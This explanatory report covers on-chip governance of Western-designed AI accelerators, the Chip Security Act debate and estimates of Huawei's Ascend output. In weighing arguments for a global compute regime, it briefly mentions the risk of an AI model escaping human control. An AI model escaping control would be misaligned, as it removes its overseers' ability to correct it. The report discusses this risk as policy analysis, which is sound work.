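# Governing only Western-designed AI chips while Chinese chips stay ungoverned

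## What governing an AI chip means and which chips it could reach

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. Hardware governance means using features in or tied to a chip to verify or limit where it is, who uses it or what it computes. Its proponents include officials who want to catch chip smugglers and researchers who want rival states to be able to check each other's promises about AI.

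A government can require such features only where the chip's designer has to comply. For the United States and its allies, that covers the large majority of the world's AI computing power, but not the chips that Huawei and other Chinese firms design and make in China. The resulting regime would be one-sided. Western-designed chips would be governed, with features that work under some authority's rules, while Chinese chips would be ungoverned unless Beijing added features of its own. Whether this gap defeats the scheme depends partly on how large the gap is and partly on what the scheme is for.

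### Designers, foundries and the reach of American law

The companies that design AI chips mostly do not make them. Nvidia and AMD design GPUs and sell them to outside customers. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip sales, Google designs the architecture of its TPUs and leaves the physical design and factory orders to Broadcom, while Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs its Trainium chips with help from Marvell and Alchip. Meta and Microsoft also have chip programmes, but Epoch AI estimates that their output is far below Google's and Amazon's.

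Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor to memory. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A rule that applies to these few companies therefore also affects nearly all their customers.

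China's AI chip supply chain is partly separate from the one that produces Western-designed chips. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* lists Huawei, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon as the leading domestic vendors. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Cambricon's chips on a process roughly equal to TSMC's 7-nanometre one. According to Epoch AI, Huawei relied on TSMC for logic dies and on foreign suppliers for memory until the United States tightened its export controls.

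US export controls can apply to chips made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, sets out the scope of its regulations in *Part 734*. They cover everything inside the United States and every item of US origin wherever it is. A GPU that TSMC makes in Taiwan could fall outside both categories, but a foreign direct product rule covers it. That rule applies to a foreign-made chip, whatever its destination, if the chip meets the technical description of an advanced AI chip and either the chip itself or the major equipment in the plant that made it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. TSMC depends on such equipment, so the rule can apply to its AI chips whichever company designed them. Being subject to the regulations does not by itself mean that an exporter needs a licence,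 but it allows the US government to require one and attach conditions.

The same rule formally covers Ascend chips. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS warned that advanced chips from companies with headquarters in China "likely are subject to the EAR", the export regulations, even when a Chinese foundry makes them, because their design or production probably involved American software or tools. It named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The United States therefore claims legal authority over these chips but lacks a way to make Huawei and its foundry obey.

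General Prohibition 10 instead forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item subject to the regulations while knowing of a violation connected with it. Penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. This may well deter a data-centre operator in a third country who also wants to buy from Nvidia, but it cannot put a new circuit into a Huawei chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that building such circuits into accelerators takes substantial work by the leading chip designers. The US can legally require Nvidia to do that work, but Huawei has no reason to do it for an American regulator.

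### Four families of mechanism

Proposals for on-chip governance vary widely in how close they are to working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as products or functional prototypes, "near-term" ones need more engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" ones are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion study of governance once models are in use, uses the same scale and roughly estimates two to three years for near-term mechanisms and five to ten for those requiring R&D. The ratings and time estimates are mainly one computer engineer's readings of the published literature. In the companion study, a second rater re-scored seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic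 on the other two.

Four families matter for a one-sided regime. The last column of the table gives Ansari's ratings from the hardware study.

| Family | What goes in | What comes out | On chips now | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A timed challenge from a server at a known place | An upper limit on the chip's distance from that server | Secure hardware on Nvidia's H100 that could sign the reply | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
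| Attestation | Measurements of the firmware and code on the chip | A signed report that an outsider can check | Attestation for cloud security on the H100 | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D against determined adversaries |
| Metering | A count of the operations the chip performs | A running total, or a halt at a cap | Performance counters for debugging | Requires R&D |
| Operating licence | A signed permission with a time limit or compute budget | Normal operation, or a slowdown or halt when the permission runs out | No governance version; Intel has sold processors with licence-activated features | Requires R&D |

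Location verification is the chip-governance mechanism closest to being ready for use. A server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that a software-only version is feasible in the near term and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The check covers only the chip's location, so a chip in a Malaysian data centre passes whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or logs in from Shenzhen.

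Attestation verifies what the chip is running, starting from a key that the manufacturer fuses into it. At start-up, the chip accepts only firmware with a valid signature, then produces a signed report of its state, which a verifier compares with the expected values. The H100 does this today so that cloud customers can trust someone else's machine. A regulator would want much more, such as evidence that a developer ran a particular safety test, kept a forbidden dataset out of training or stayed under a compute limit.

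Ansari finds two obstacles to relying on the H100's protected mode. First, it did not yet cover jobs that span many GPUs, and frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands of them. Second, its designers built it to keep cloud tenants apart and did not try to stop an owner from physically attacking the chip. This is a concern because researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, an older technology of the same kind. In one research alternative that needs no live report, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and an inspector later re-runs samples of the training to check that the results match.

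Metering would need more trustworthy counters than the H100 has. The chip already counts its floating-point operations, memory accesses and power use, but Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A single H100 running at its peak 8-bit rate of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need roughly 160 years to perform that many, so someone would also have to add up the counts from thousands of chips and establish which of them worked on the same model.

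An operating licence uses the meter to limit how much a chip can compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) describes a version in which each chip has a finite compute budget and its owner must apply to an outside authority for more. Petrie has designed a circuit for this, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. A block generates a random number, and the authority signs a licence that matches it. The block then checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory and, if it is valid, adds to its allowance. The random number prevents an owner from reusing a licence. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its piece of logic and the chip stops computing correctly.

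Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would take up about 400 million transistors, or half of one per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that a block this small has room for defences against voltage glitches and power analysis, the standard ways of attacking smartcards. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee instead puts the checks in one separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Nobody has fabricated either design or tested it against physical attack.

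Under one RAND proposal, a chip whose licence lapsed would keep running at 1 per cent of normal performance. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested a more selective limit in a simulation of Nvidia's older A100. Cutting the chip's cache capacity to an eighth reduced its speed by as much as 80 per cent on the calculations that process a prompt, but hardly affected those that generate the reply, and it required negligible extra circuitry. These results come only from simulation, and the paper describes hardware enforcement in general as consisting largely of policy proposals.

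How ready a mechanism is also depends on whom it has to stop. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary. Commercial firms will mostly look for flaws in firmware, well-funded criminal or other non-state groups can buy equipment for electrical attacks, and states can edit circuits with an ion beam or plant a backdoor at the foundry. Editing chips one at a time does not scale to thousands of them, so the realistic aim against a state is to make tampering leave traces an inspector can find. The companion study's findings on rules for running models are bleaker. Fifteen of its twenty mechanisms rest on technology already in commercial production, but Ansari rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself.

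Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips carried them. If work started in 2026, that point would come some time between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari guesses that the West could lose its manufacturing leverage as early as 2032 or keep it until about 2036. Meters and licences face this timing problem, but location checks in software largely avoid it because they can run on chips that customers already own.

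### Counting chips: output and stock

Chips differ too much in power for a plain count to mean anything, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Epoch AI rates at 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations a second, against about 1,980 trillion for the H100, the calculation is:

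1,550 ÷ 1,980 ≈ 0.78 H100e per chip

A hundred thousand 910Cs therefore amount to about 78,000 H100e. The measure uses specifications on paper and ignores memory, networking and software, any of which can make a chip perform worse than its rating.

Coverage share, the fraction of AI compute that governed chips supply, can be measured against new output, meaning what each company ships in a given period, or against installed stock, meaning everything shipped so far and still in use. Huawei's 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 3 per cent of that quarter's output by the major designers, on the figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*. Its shipments over 2024 and 2025 together, about 710,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate, were between 3 and 4 per cent of a world stock of around 20 million. The two shares happen to be close, but they would diverge quickly if Chinese output grew faster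 or slower than everyone else's, and the share of new output would change first.

The distinction matters even more for Western chips, because a new on-chip feature reaches the stock only through new output. If the stock multiplies by *g* each year and every new chip carries the feature, the older chips' share after *n* years is 1/*g*<sup>*n*</sup>. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world stock tripled in 2025. At that pace the older chips would be a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two; if growth slowed to a doubling, they would be a half and then a quarter. Aarne and colleagues allow longer, four years, mainly because designers would not all add the feature at the same time. Although the older chips' share would shrink, around 20 million H100e of them would remain until they wore out, which matters little for some purposes but is a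 serious problem for others.

### Four purposes and four tests

*Keeping chips from China* is the purpose closest to current law. The aim is to deny China the governed chips themselves, so the lack of the feature in Huawei's chips is not an objection. The checks are useful to the extent that they keep out computing power China could not replace from its own factories. Domestic supply reduces the value of blocking each smuggled Nvidia chip, but would eliminate it only if Chinese chips were good enough and plentiful enough to fill the gap.

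Export law calls that condition foreign availability. In everyday use, the term means that suppliers not bound by a control offer a comparable product. The legal definition in BIS's *Part 768* requires that the item be available in fact to the country in question, come from a non-US source, be of comparable quality, and exist in sufficient quantity to make the American control ineffective. If the Secretary of Commerce finds all four, the government must lift the national-security control or grant the disputed licence, unless there is a foreign-policy reason to refuse the licence or the President overrides the finding. A President who overrides it must then negotiate with the supplying country's government to end the availability.

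Ascend chips clearly meet the conditions on source and availability, but whether they meet those on quality and quantity is debatable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power, which looks far from sufficient. But for a country such as China, the regulation defines a sufficient quantity by military needs, which, read literally, would take fewer chips to meet. A few hundred thousand Ascends might be enough for an army but far too few for China's AI companies. The text dates from the 1990s (its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia and Latvia), and it fits poorly with a policy that aims to slow a whole industry.

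*Enforcing rules on domestic developers* depends mainly on whether those developers use governed chips and whether they could switch to ungoverned ones, and little on how many chips Huawei makes. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. An American developer that switched to Huawei's Ascend chips would also be subject to General Prohibition 10.

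It is harder to say whether on-chip features would add enough, for this purpose, to what a regulator could learn more cheaply from cloud providers. They already hold billing records, chip-hours and power data, which Ansari rates a strong fit for domestic regulation, ahead of on-chip metering. This purpose does involve the easiest adversary to guard against, a commercial firm with a reputation to protect and a legal department.

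*Blocking misuse by small actors*, such as a criminal group that wants to adapt a model for cyberattacks, depends on the absolute amount of compute they can obtain outside the regime, which must fall short of what the harm requires. If the job takes a hundred chips and the group can get them, it doesn't matter whether ungoverned chips are 3 per cent of the world total or 0.3 per cent. The compute required falls as algorithms improve, and fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it. Older Western chips that are already installed weaken the regime here as much as Chinese chips do.

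*Verifying an international agreement* sets the strictest standard. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that wherever enough capacity exists to violate the agreement, that capacity must be under control. They divide the task into stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip into monitored facilities, and finding hidden capacity. A regime that leaves out China's chips fails this test if China is a party and its ungoverned chips add up to more than the agreed threshold. On-chip features are only one way to pass the test. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and power and network measurements from outside the chip could cover an Ascend cluster that has no governance features, provided that China let the inspectors in. Western chips would also be hard to account for, because hundreds of thousands to millions of existing AI chips have no publicly known owner.

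## The main answers and who holds them

People who have considered governing only Western-designed chips give four main answers: it is self-defeating, it is useful as it stands, it is a first step, or it is worth little until China joins. Most of the public argument has been about the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require exporters to verify where their advanced AI chips are. Trade associations and supporters of export controls therefore argue mainly about location checks. Researchers who want international agreements on AI have more ambitious features in mind, such as attestation and operating licences.

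### It defeats itself

This argument depends on how foreign buyers would react.

1. Required features make Western chips slower or dearer, give attackers a new way in, and make the US government's hold over the chips more visible.
2. Foreign customers, including friendly governments, will trust such chips less, whether or not their fears are justified.
3. Chinese suppliers offer chips without American features and will advertise the difference.
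4. Some customers will therefore buy Chinese chips instead, and Western suppliers will lose market share.
5. Every such purchase puts more computing power outside the regime.

Conclusion: the regime shrinks its own coverage, and American influence over the world's AI shrinks with it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that has long opposed backdoors in encryption, makes most of this case. It points out that the same chips would run in American and allied government, military and business systems. An attacker who found a flaw in the location feature could learn where those chips are, and might use the feature to disable them. The extra components and processing would slow the chips somewhat, which matters more in a large cluster, and companies would spend money on monitoring that they could have spent on research. The group expects these drawbacks, and worries about privacy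 and data sovereignty, to turn some countries towards other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Flynn calls allies' worries about American technology unfounded but expects a tracking mandate to deepen them. Flynn predicts that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free", leaving partner countries to choose between faster American systems and Chinese ones that they might see as more private. This argument holds even if location checks are perfectly secure, because it depends only on what buyers believe. Flynn supports it by noting that some countries want to replace American software with open-source alternatives and that Chinese telecoms companies sell highly sensitive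 systems to US partners. Neither example involves AI chips, and a buyer who gives up an American chip may lose much more performance than one who changes office software.

Other trade associations focus more on whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes "blanket mandates" for untested features and warns that rushed legislation could undermine global trust in American chips. TechNet, which represents technology companies, also objects on grounds of competitiveness and data sovereignty.

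Nvidia objects to some controls and has built others. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), the company opposes hardware that could disable a GPU without its owner's consent. It argues that such controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" and create a single point of failure in equipment such as hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. It makes an exception for optional software that the user controls.

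By December 2026 Nvidia had deployed its own software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent smuggling, its chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). Huang took no position on the bill in that statement, but he said America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. A day before his testimony, Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign clients. If that is right, the requirement will show, if imperfectly, whether tracking drives buyers away. A supplier's contract terms may alarm a foreign government less than an American law would.

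Governing Western chips alone would be self-defeating only if buyers switching to Chinese chips put more computing power out of the regime's reach than its checks kept under control. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* raises the possibility of a wider move away from American technology, but adds that Huawei and other Chinese competitors remain far behind in quality and scale.

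### It is useful as it stands

Supporters of the Chip Security Act start from what Western chips already do for China.

1. Computing power largely decides who leads in AI, and Western-designed chips supply most of it.
2. China cannot yet make enough good chips to do without them.
3. Smugglers are taking Western chips into China now, and BIS lacks the resources to stop them.
4. Location checks would make smuggling harder, dearer and easier to detect, and current chips can support them.
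5. With such checks in place, Washington could approve sales that it would otherwise refuse for fear of smuggling.

Conclusion: the checks are worth having now, whatever features Chinese chips carry.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* contains all five steps. To show that China depends on Western chips, the fund points out that leading Chinese models were trained on them, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried and failed to train on Huawei's chips, and that Huawei's founder has said his company's chips lag America's by a generation. The fund's figure for Huawei's annual output is already out of date, and the case for China's dependence weakens as that output grows.

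The bill's sponsors stress smuggling. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China and helped introduce the bill, cited a smuggling indictment as evidence that China will do whatever it must to catch up. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Both sides now accept that some chips get through, though they can still disagree about how many.

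Erich Grunewald of IAPS, a think tank that estimated the cost of a software location check, told the publication Transformer how chips are usually smuggled into China. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, someone relabels them and ships them on to China, and the shell company disappears. Because the first import is legal, an export licence alone gives little warning. A location check after the sale could show that the chips had moved.

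FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members of Congress to support the bill for the same reason. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), a commentary that the Heritage Foundation republished, argues that the checks are worth requiring even if they are imperfect. A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a timed signal but can't make it arrive sooner, so interference only enlarges the area where the chip might be, and an implausibly large area is itself a warning. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, went further in January 2024. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, it called for on-chip mechanisms that would also require users to report processing data to manufacturers.

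The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks, responds to the fear of losing customers in *The Chip Security Act*. It accepts that American policy can push buyers towards China but blames broad export restrictions. The fund argues that without location checks, Washington can either refuse chips to countries where smuggling is likely, which encourages them to invest in Chinese technology, or sell to them and lose some of the chips to smugglers. With checks, it could sell to them at less risk. Both camps therefore believe that bad American policy will drive buyers away, but they disagree about which policy would do so. The answer may differ between buyers. A company that could not otherwise get an export licence has reason to welcome a tracked chip, while one that already buys freely would be tracked without gaining any new access to chips.

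They also disagree about where the law would lead. The fund says that the bill's text rules out any requirement for a kill switch, and that a software update could check a chip's location without being able to disable the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is concerned about what might follow. The Senate version would require two departments to study ways of modifying the function of illegally obtained chips. A law can order a study of a feature without requiring anyone to install it, so both can be right about the text and still disagree about whether the study would lead to a mandate.

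Nvidia may agree with supporters that the checks would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account.

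The argument also depends on Washington maintaining its policy of keeping advanced chips from China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that location verification makes sense only under that policy, which might not last. The US government had already relaxed its controls on certain Nvidia chips. If it openly sold China the best chips, verifying their location would serve little purpose.

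Another argument for governing only Western chips does not depend on export policy. In *Part III* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see value in governed chips even if only the few data centres that train the most powerful models have them. Developers could use the chips to back up what they report about their training and safety tests. Aarne and Petrie expect less from chips that enforce rules in only some data centres, because a developer willing to break the rules openly would also be willing to move its work to ungoverned chips.

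### It is a first step

Some researchers value a one-sided regime mainly for what it could become.

1. States will accept limits on AI more readily if they can check that their rivals are keeping to them.
2. Features in chips could provide those checks, but only after someone has built them, tested them and persuaded other states to trust them.
3. Export controls give governments and chip buyers a reason to start using such features now.
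4. Early, voluntary checks build confidence, and an established practice can grow into a formal agreement.

Conclusion: a one-sided regime is worth starting even if its direct effect is small.

Aarne and Petrie describe how this could happen. They expect checks on exported chips to be among the earliest uses of the technology. The United States restricts sales to several countries because it fears Chinese companies will use the chips there or someone will re-export them. Many buyers in those countries would like to prove they are complying with their licences. The seller's government has to trust the mechanism for this purpose, but its rivals don't have to.

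The next users could be the developers of the most powerful models, who could publish signed evidence of how they had trained and tested each model they released. If governed chips were scarce, developers could use them only for the final safety tests, which would take far fewer chips than training. Developers who could see their competitors following the same safety practices would feel less pressure to abandon them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such ad hoc checks could develop into an international agreement, as other confidence-building measures are meant to. In the most developed version, every new data-centre AI chip would carry the mechanism, and member states would follow common safety rules and jointly limit what non-members could obtain, somewhat as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

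The hardware that starts this process may not be suitable for completing it. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security features to fall short, because chip companies design them against weaker attackers and under pressure to release products quickly. A rival state might also suspect a hidden backdoor. Their proposed remedies include a joint review of existing designs and a new design that the states develop together. Another option is to put two security processors on each chip, one from each bloc, and have the chip lock itself if their outputs disagree. American companies that had already run a location or attestation system would bring useful experience to such a project, but China would still have good reason to refuse their designs.

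A regime could also expand to cover more countries' chips or to require more functions on the chips it already covers. The Chip Security Act covers only American exports but directs the government to consider further functions, including ways to verify what a chip is computing. An agreement on AI training would need some form of this verification. Yet ITI's Flynn argues in Dataquest that even mentioning workload checks will make foreign customers more suspicious. If so, the functions most useful to a future agreement are also the most likely to reduce a one-sided system's coverage in the meantime.

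### It has little worth without China

For those who want to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, coverage has to be close to complete.

1. The gravest danger comes from training very powerful models, wherever the training takes place.
2. Preventing it means limiting everyone who could assemble enough chips.
3. A government or company that wants to exceed the limit can use ungoverned chips.
4. China makes such chips, and American law cannot put limits into them.
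5. Only an agreement that includes China can bring them in.

Conclusion: rules for Western chips alone cannot prevent the danger, so governments should put agreement first.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues for a worldwide system that would let governments halt all AI training above a compute threshold. Its authors, who include Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI, fear catastrophic misuse and a permanent loss of human control over AI. They argue that safety tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, because nobody can test for a danger that nobody has foreseen. Compute is measurable, and a government can restrict it before a training run produces anything. The system would rely on chip features, supply-chain tracking and legal rules, and the paper warns that it is liable to collapse if any of the three is missing.

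The paper cites an estimate that developers could reach dangerous levels of capability as early as 2027 or 2028. This supports its case for a quick agreement and its doubts about a plan that widens slowly. It is also a problem for the paper's own proposal, since a tamper-proof limit on each chip's computation would have to be developed and put on most chips by then.

Aarne and Petrie agree with much of this reasoning. They write that "most real-world policy goals will require some level of assurance" that everyone relevant is following the rules. Governments that suspect secret training on ungoverned chips may keep racing in secret, whatever they have promised in public. But Aarne and Petrie differ from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* on how much ungoverned compute a regime can tolerate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects regulators to keep revising the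 threshold as algorithms improve, and each reduction would mean that fewer Chinese chips were enough to break the rules. Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, who will stay ahead and can use their stronger models for defence, so they think it is probably enough to govern the most advanced models of the day. Their reply is persuasive for dangers that a stronger defender can counter, but less so for a model that escapes human control, if one such model anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

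Even the case for a global halt is compatible with one-sided measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists export controls among its tools, which a single government can impose. It also calls for planning to begin now, without assuming that the political will for an agreement already exists. The position is therefore mostly about priorities. Someone arguing that a one-sided regime is not worth building at all would also have to show that it makes agreement less likely, for instance by convincing Beijing that chip governance is an American weapon.

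Several participants give more than one answer because they have different purposes in mind. Aarne and Petrie think that one-sided checks can help with export licences today and can start a process that leads to agreement, but cannot by themselves prevent dangerous training worldwide. Nvidia opposes controls built into its chips but uses its own software against smugglers. Flynn accepts that companies may have sound commercial reasons to verify location, although ITI opposes a government mandate.

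### The facts in dispute

Seven factual questions divide the four answers.

1. How much of the world's AI compute can China supply, and how fast is its share growing? The case for location checks is strongest while China still needs large numbers of foreign chips, and buyers elsewhere can switch to Huawei only if it has chips to spare.
2. What could someone do with that share, short of catching up with American developers?
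3. What do location checks add to ordinary enforcement? ITI would rather give BIS more money and staff. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also doubts that a location tells officials enough unless they know who controls the server.
4. How would buyers behave? They might avoid a governed chip, ignore the feature, or welcome it as the price of an export licence.
5. What would governance cost the West in a race with China? The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects even slightly slower chips to delay American AI and help China close the gap. A location check that needs only a software update should cost far less than a meter or licence built into the chip.
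6. How firm a grip would governed chips give Washington on American developers, beyond what it could get through cloud providers?
7. Would a one-sided start bring agreement with China closer? A working system might give Beijing something to inspect, copy or join, or it might persuade Beijing to build up its own chip industry and stay out.

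## How many AI chips China makes and what share of world compute they supply

Chinese companies will probably supply 3 to 5 per cent of the AI computing power shipped worldwide in 2026, most of it from Huawei. Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so analysts estimate the number from how much silicon and memory the company can get.

### How analysts estimate output

A foundry prints many copies of a processor's circuitry on each silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into separate dies. Defects ruin some of the dies, and the share that works is the yield. A packaging plant joins one or more good dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another so that they can feed data to the processor quickly. Either part can run out first, so there are two limits to work out:

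chips that logic allows = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

chips that memory allows = gigabytes of usable HBM ÷ gigabytes per chip

The number of finished chips is the lower limit minus any packaging losses. Multiplying that number by the chip's H100e rating gives the computing power.

Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, if a phone chip of 137 square millimetres yields 70 per cent, an 800-square-millimetre die with the same defect density would yield 12 per cent. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres. At that defect density, a standard wafer would produce about 14 good dies, enough for seven chips. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and a wafer would produce about 50 good ones, enough for 25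 chips. The 950 is rated at only 0.5 H100e, against 0.78 for the 910C, but the wafer would still provide more than twice as much total computing power. SMIC's real yields may be quite different, though smaller dies would still have an advantage.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that Chinese foundries may be struggling to make powerful chips at scale, which may explain why Huawei replaced its best chip with a weaker one. McGuire also says TSMC may have made most or even all of the earlier 910Bs and 910Cs.

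TSMC made many of the dies in Huawei's AI chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies in violation of export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for at most about 1.45 million chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo in 2024. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026 but thought SMIC would by then have more than enough capacity to replace them.

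Estimates of that capacity vary. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced production at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan to raise 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000. JP Morgan estimates that a wafer at SMIC takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At that pace, wafers started after April mostly become the next year's chips.

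Memory has been scarcer than logic. Each 910C needs 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or eight of the 16-gigabyte stacks that China stockpiled before American controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024. By Patel and colleagues' count, China obtained 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement.

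### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It bases the 2026 figure on its estimate of how many chips each source of memory could support.

For the stockpile, it assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks and that 80 per cent of its memory ended up in working chips. That leaves about 133 million gigabytes. Production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 97 million, and the remaining 36 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled into China in 2025 spared enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, bringing the total to 430,000.

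The 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR is for processing prompts, which takes a lot of computation but less memory traffic, so Huawei can give it slower memory that is easier to obtain. The 950DT is for generating replies and for training, and needs HBM. The last two columns below apply the chips' ratings to Epoch AI's unit estimates.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
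|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or saved by smuggling | 430,000 | 0.78 | 335,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | 0.59 | about 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth about 23 million H100e. The comparison is then:

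0.88 million ÷ 23 million ≈ 3.8 per cent

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's output would be only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

The largest figure in the table, 750,000 for the 950PR, is also the weakest. It is a production target reported by Tom's Hardware, and Huawei might miss it. Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but both numbers depend on Huawei's own plans. Epoch AI infers the smuggled quantity from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and describes this estimate as highly speculative.

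Counting chips understates Nvidia's lead over Huawei and overstates Huawei's growth. In 2026, Nvidia ships four times as many chips as Huawei but about 26 times as much computing power, because its average chip is worth about 3.9 H100 equivalents and Huawei's about 0.6. Huawei's chip shipments nearly double that year, but the computing power it ships grows by only about half because the 950 replaces a stronger chip.

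### Rival estimates

Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | | |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only | |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000, given in June 2025, covered all Chinese AI chips, according to McGuire. People familiar with Huawei's plans put the company's own output at 300,000 to 400,000, and Patel and colleagues rejected the department's figure as far too low. The estimates may differ partly because the sources count different chips. An estimate of what China can make by itself would exclude chips with TSMC dies and Korean memory, which made up much of Huawei's output that year.

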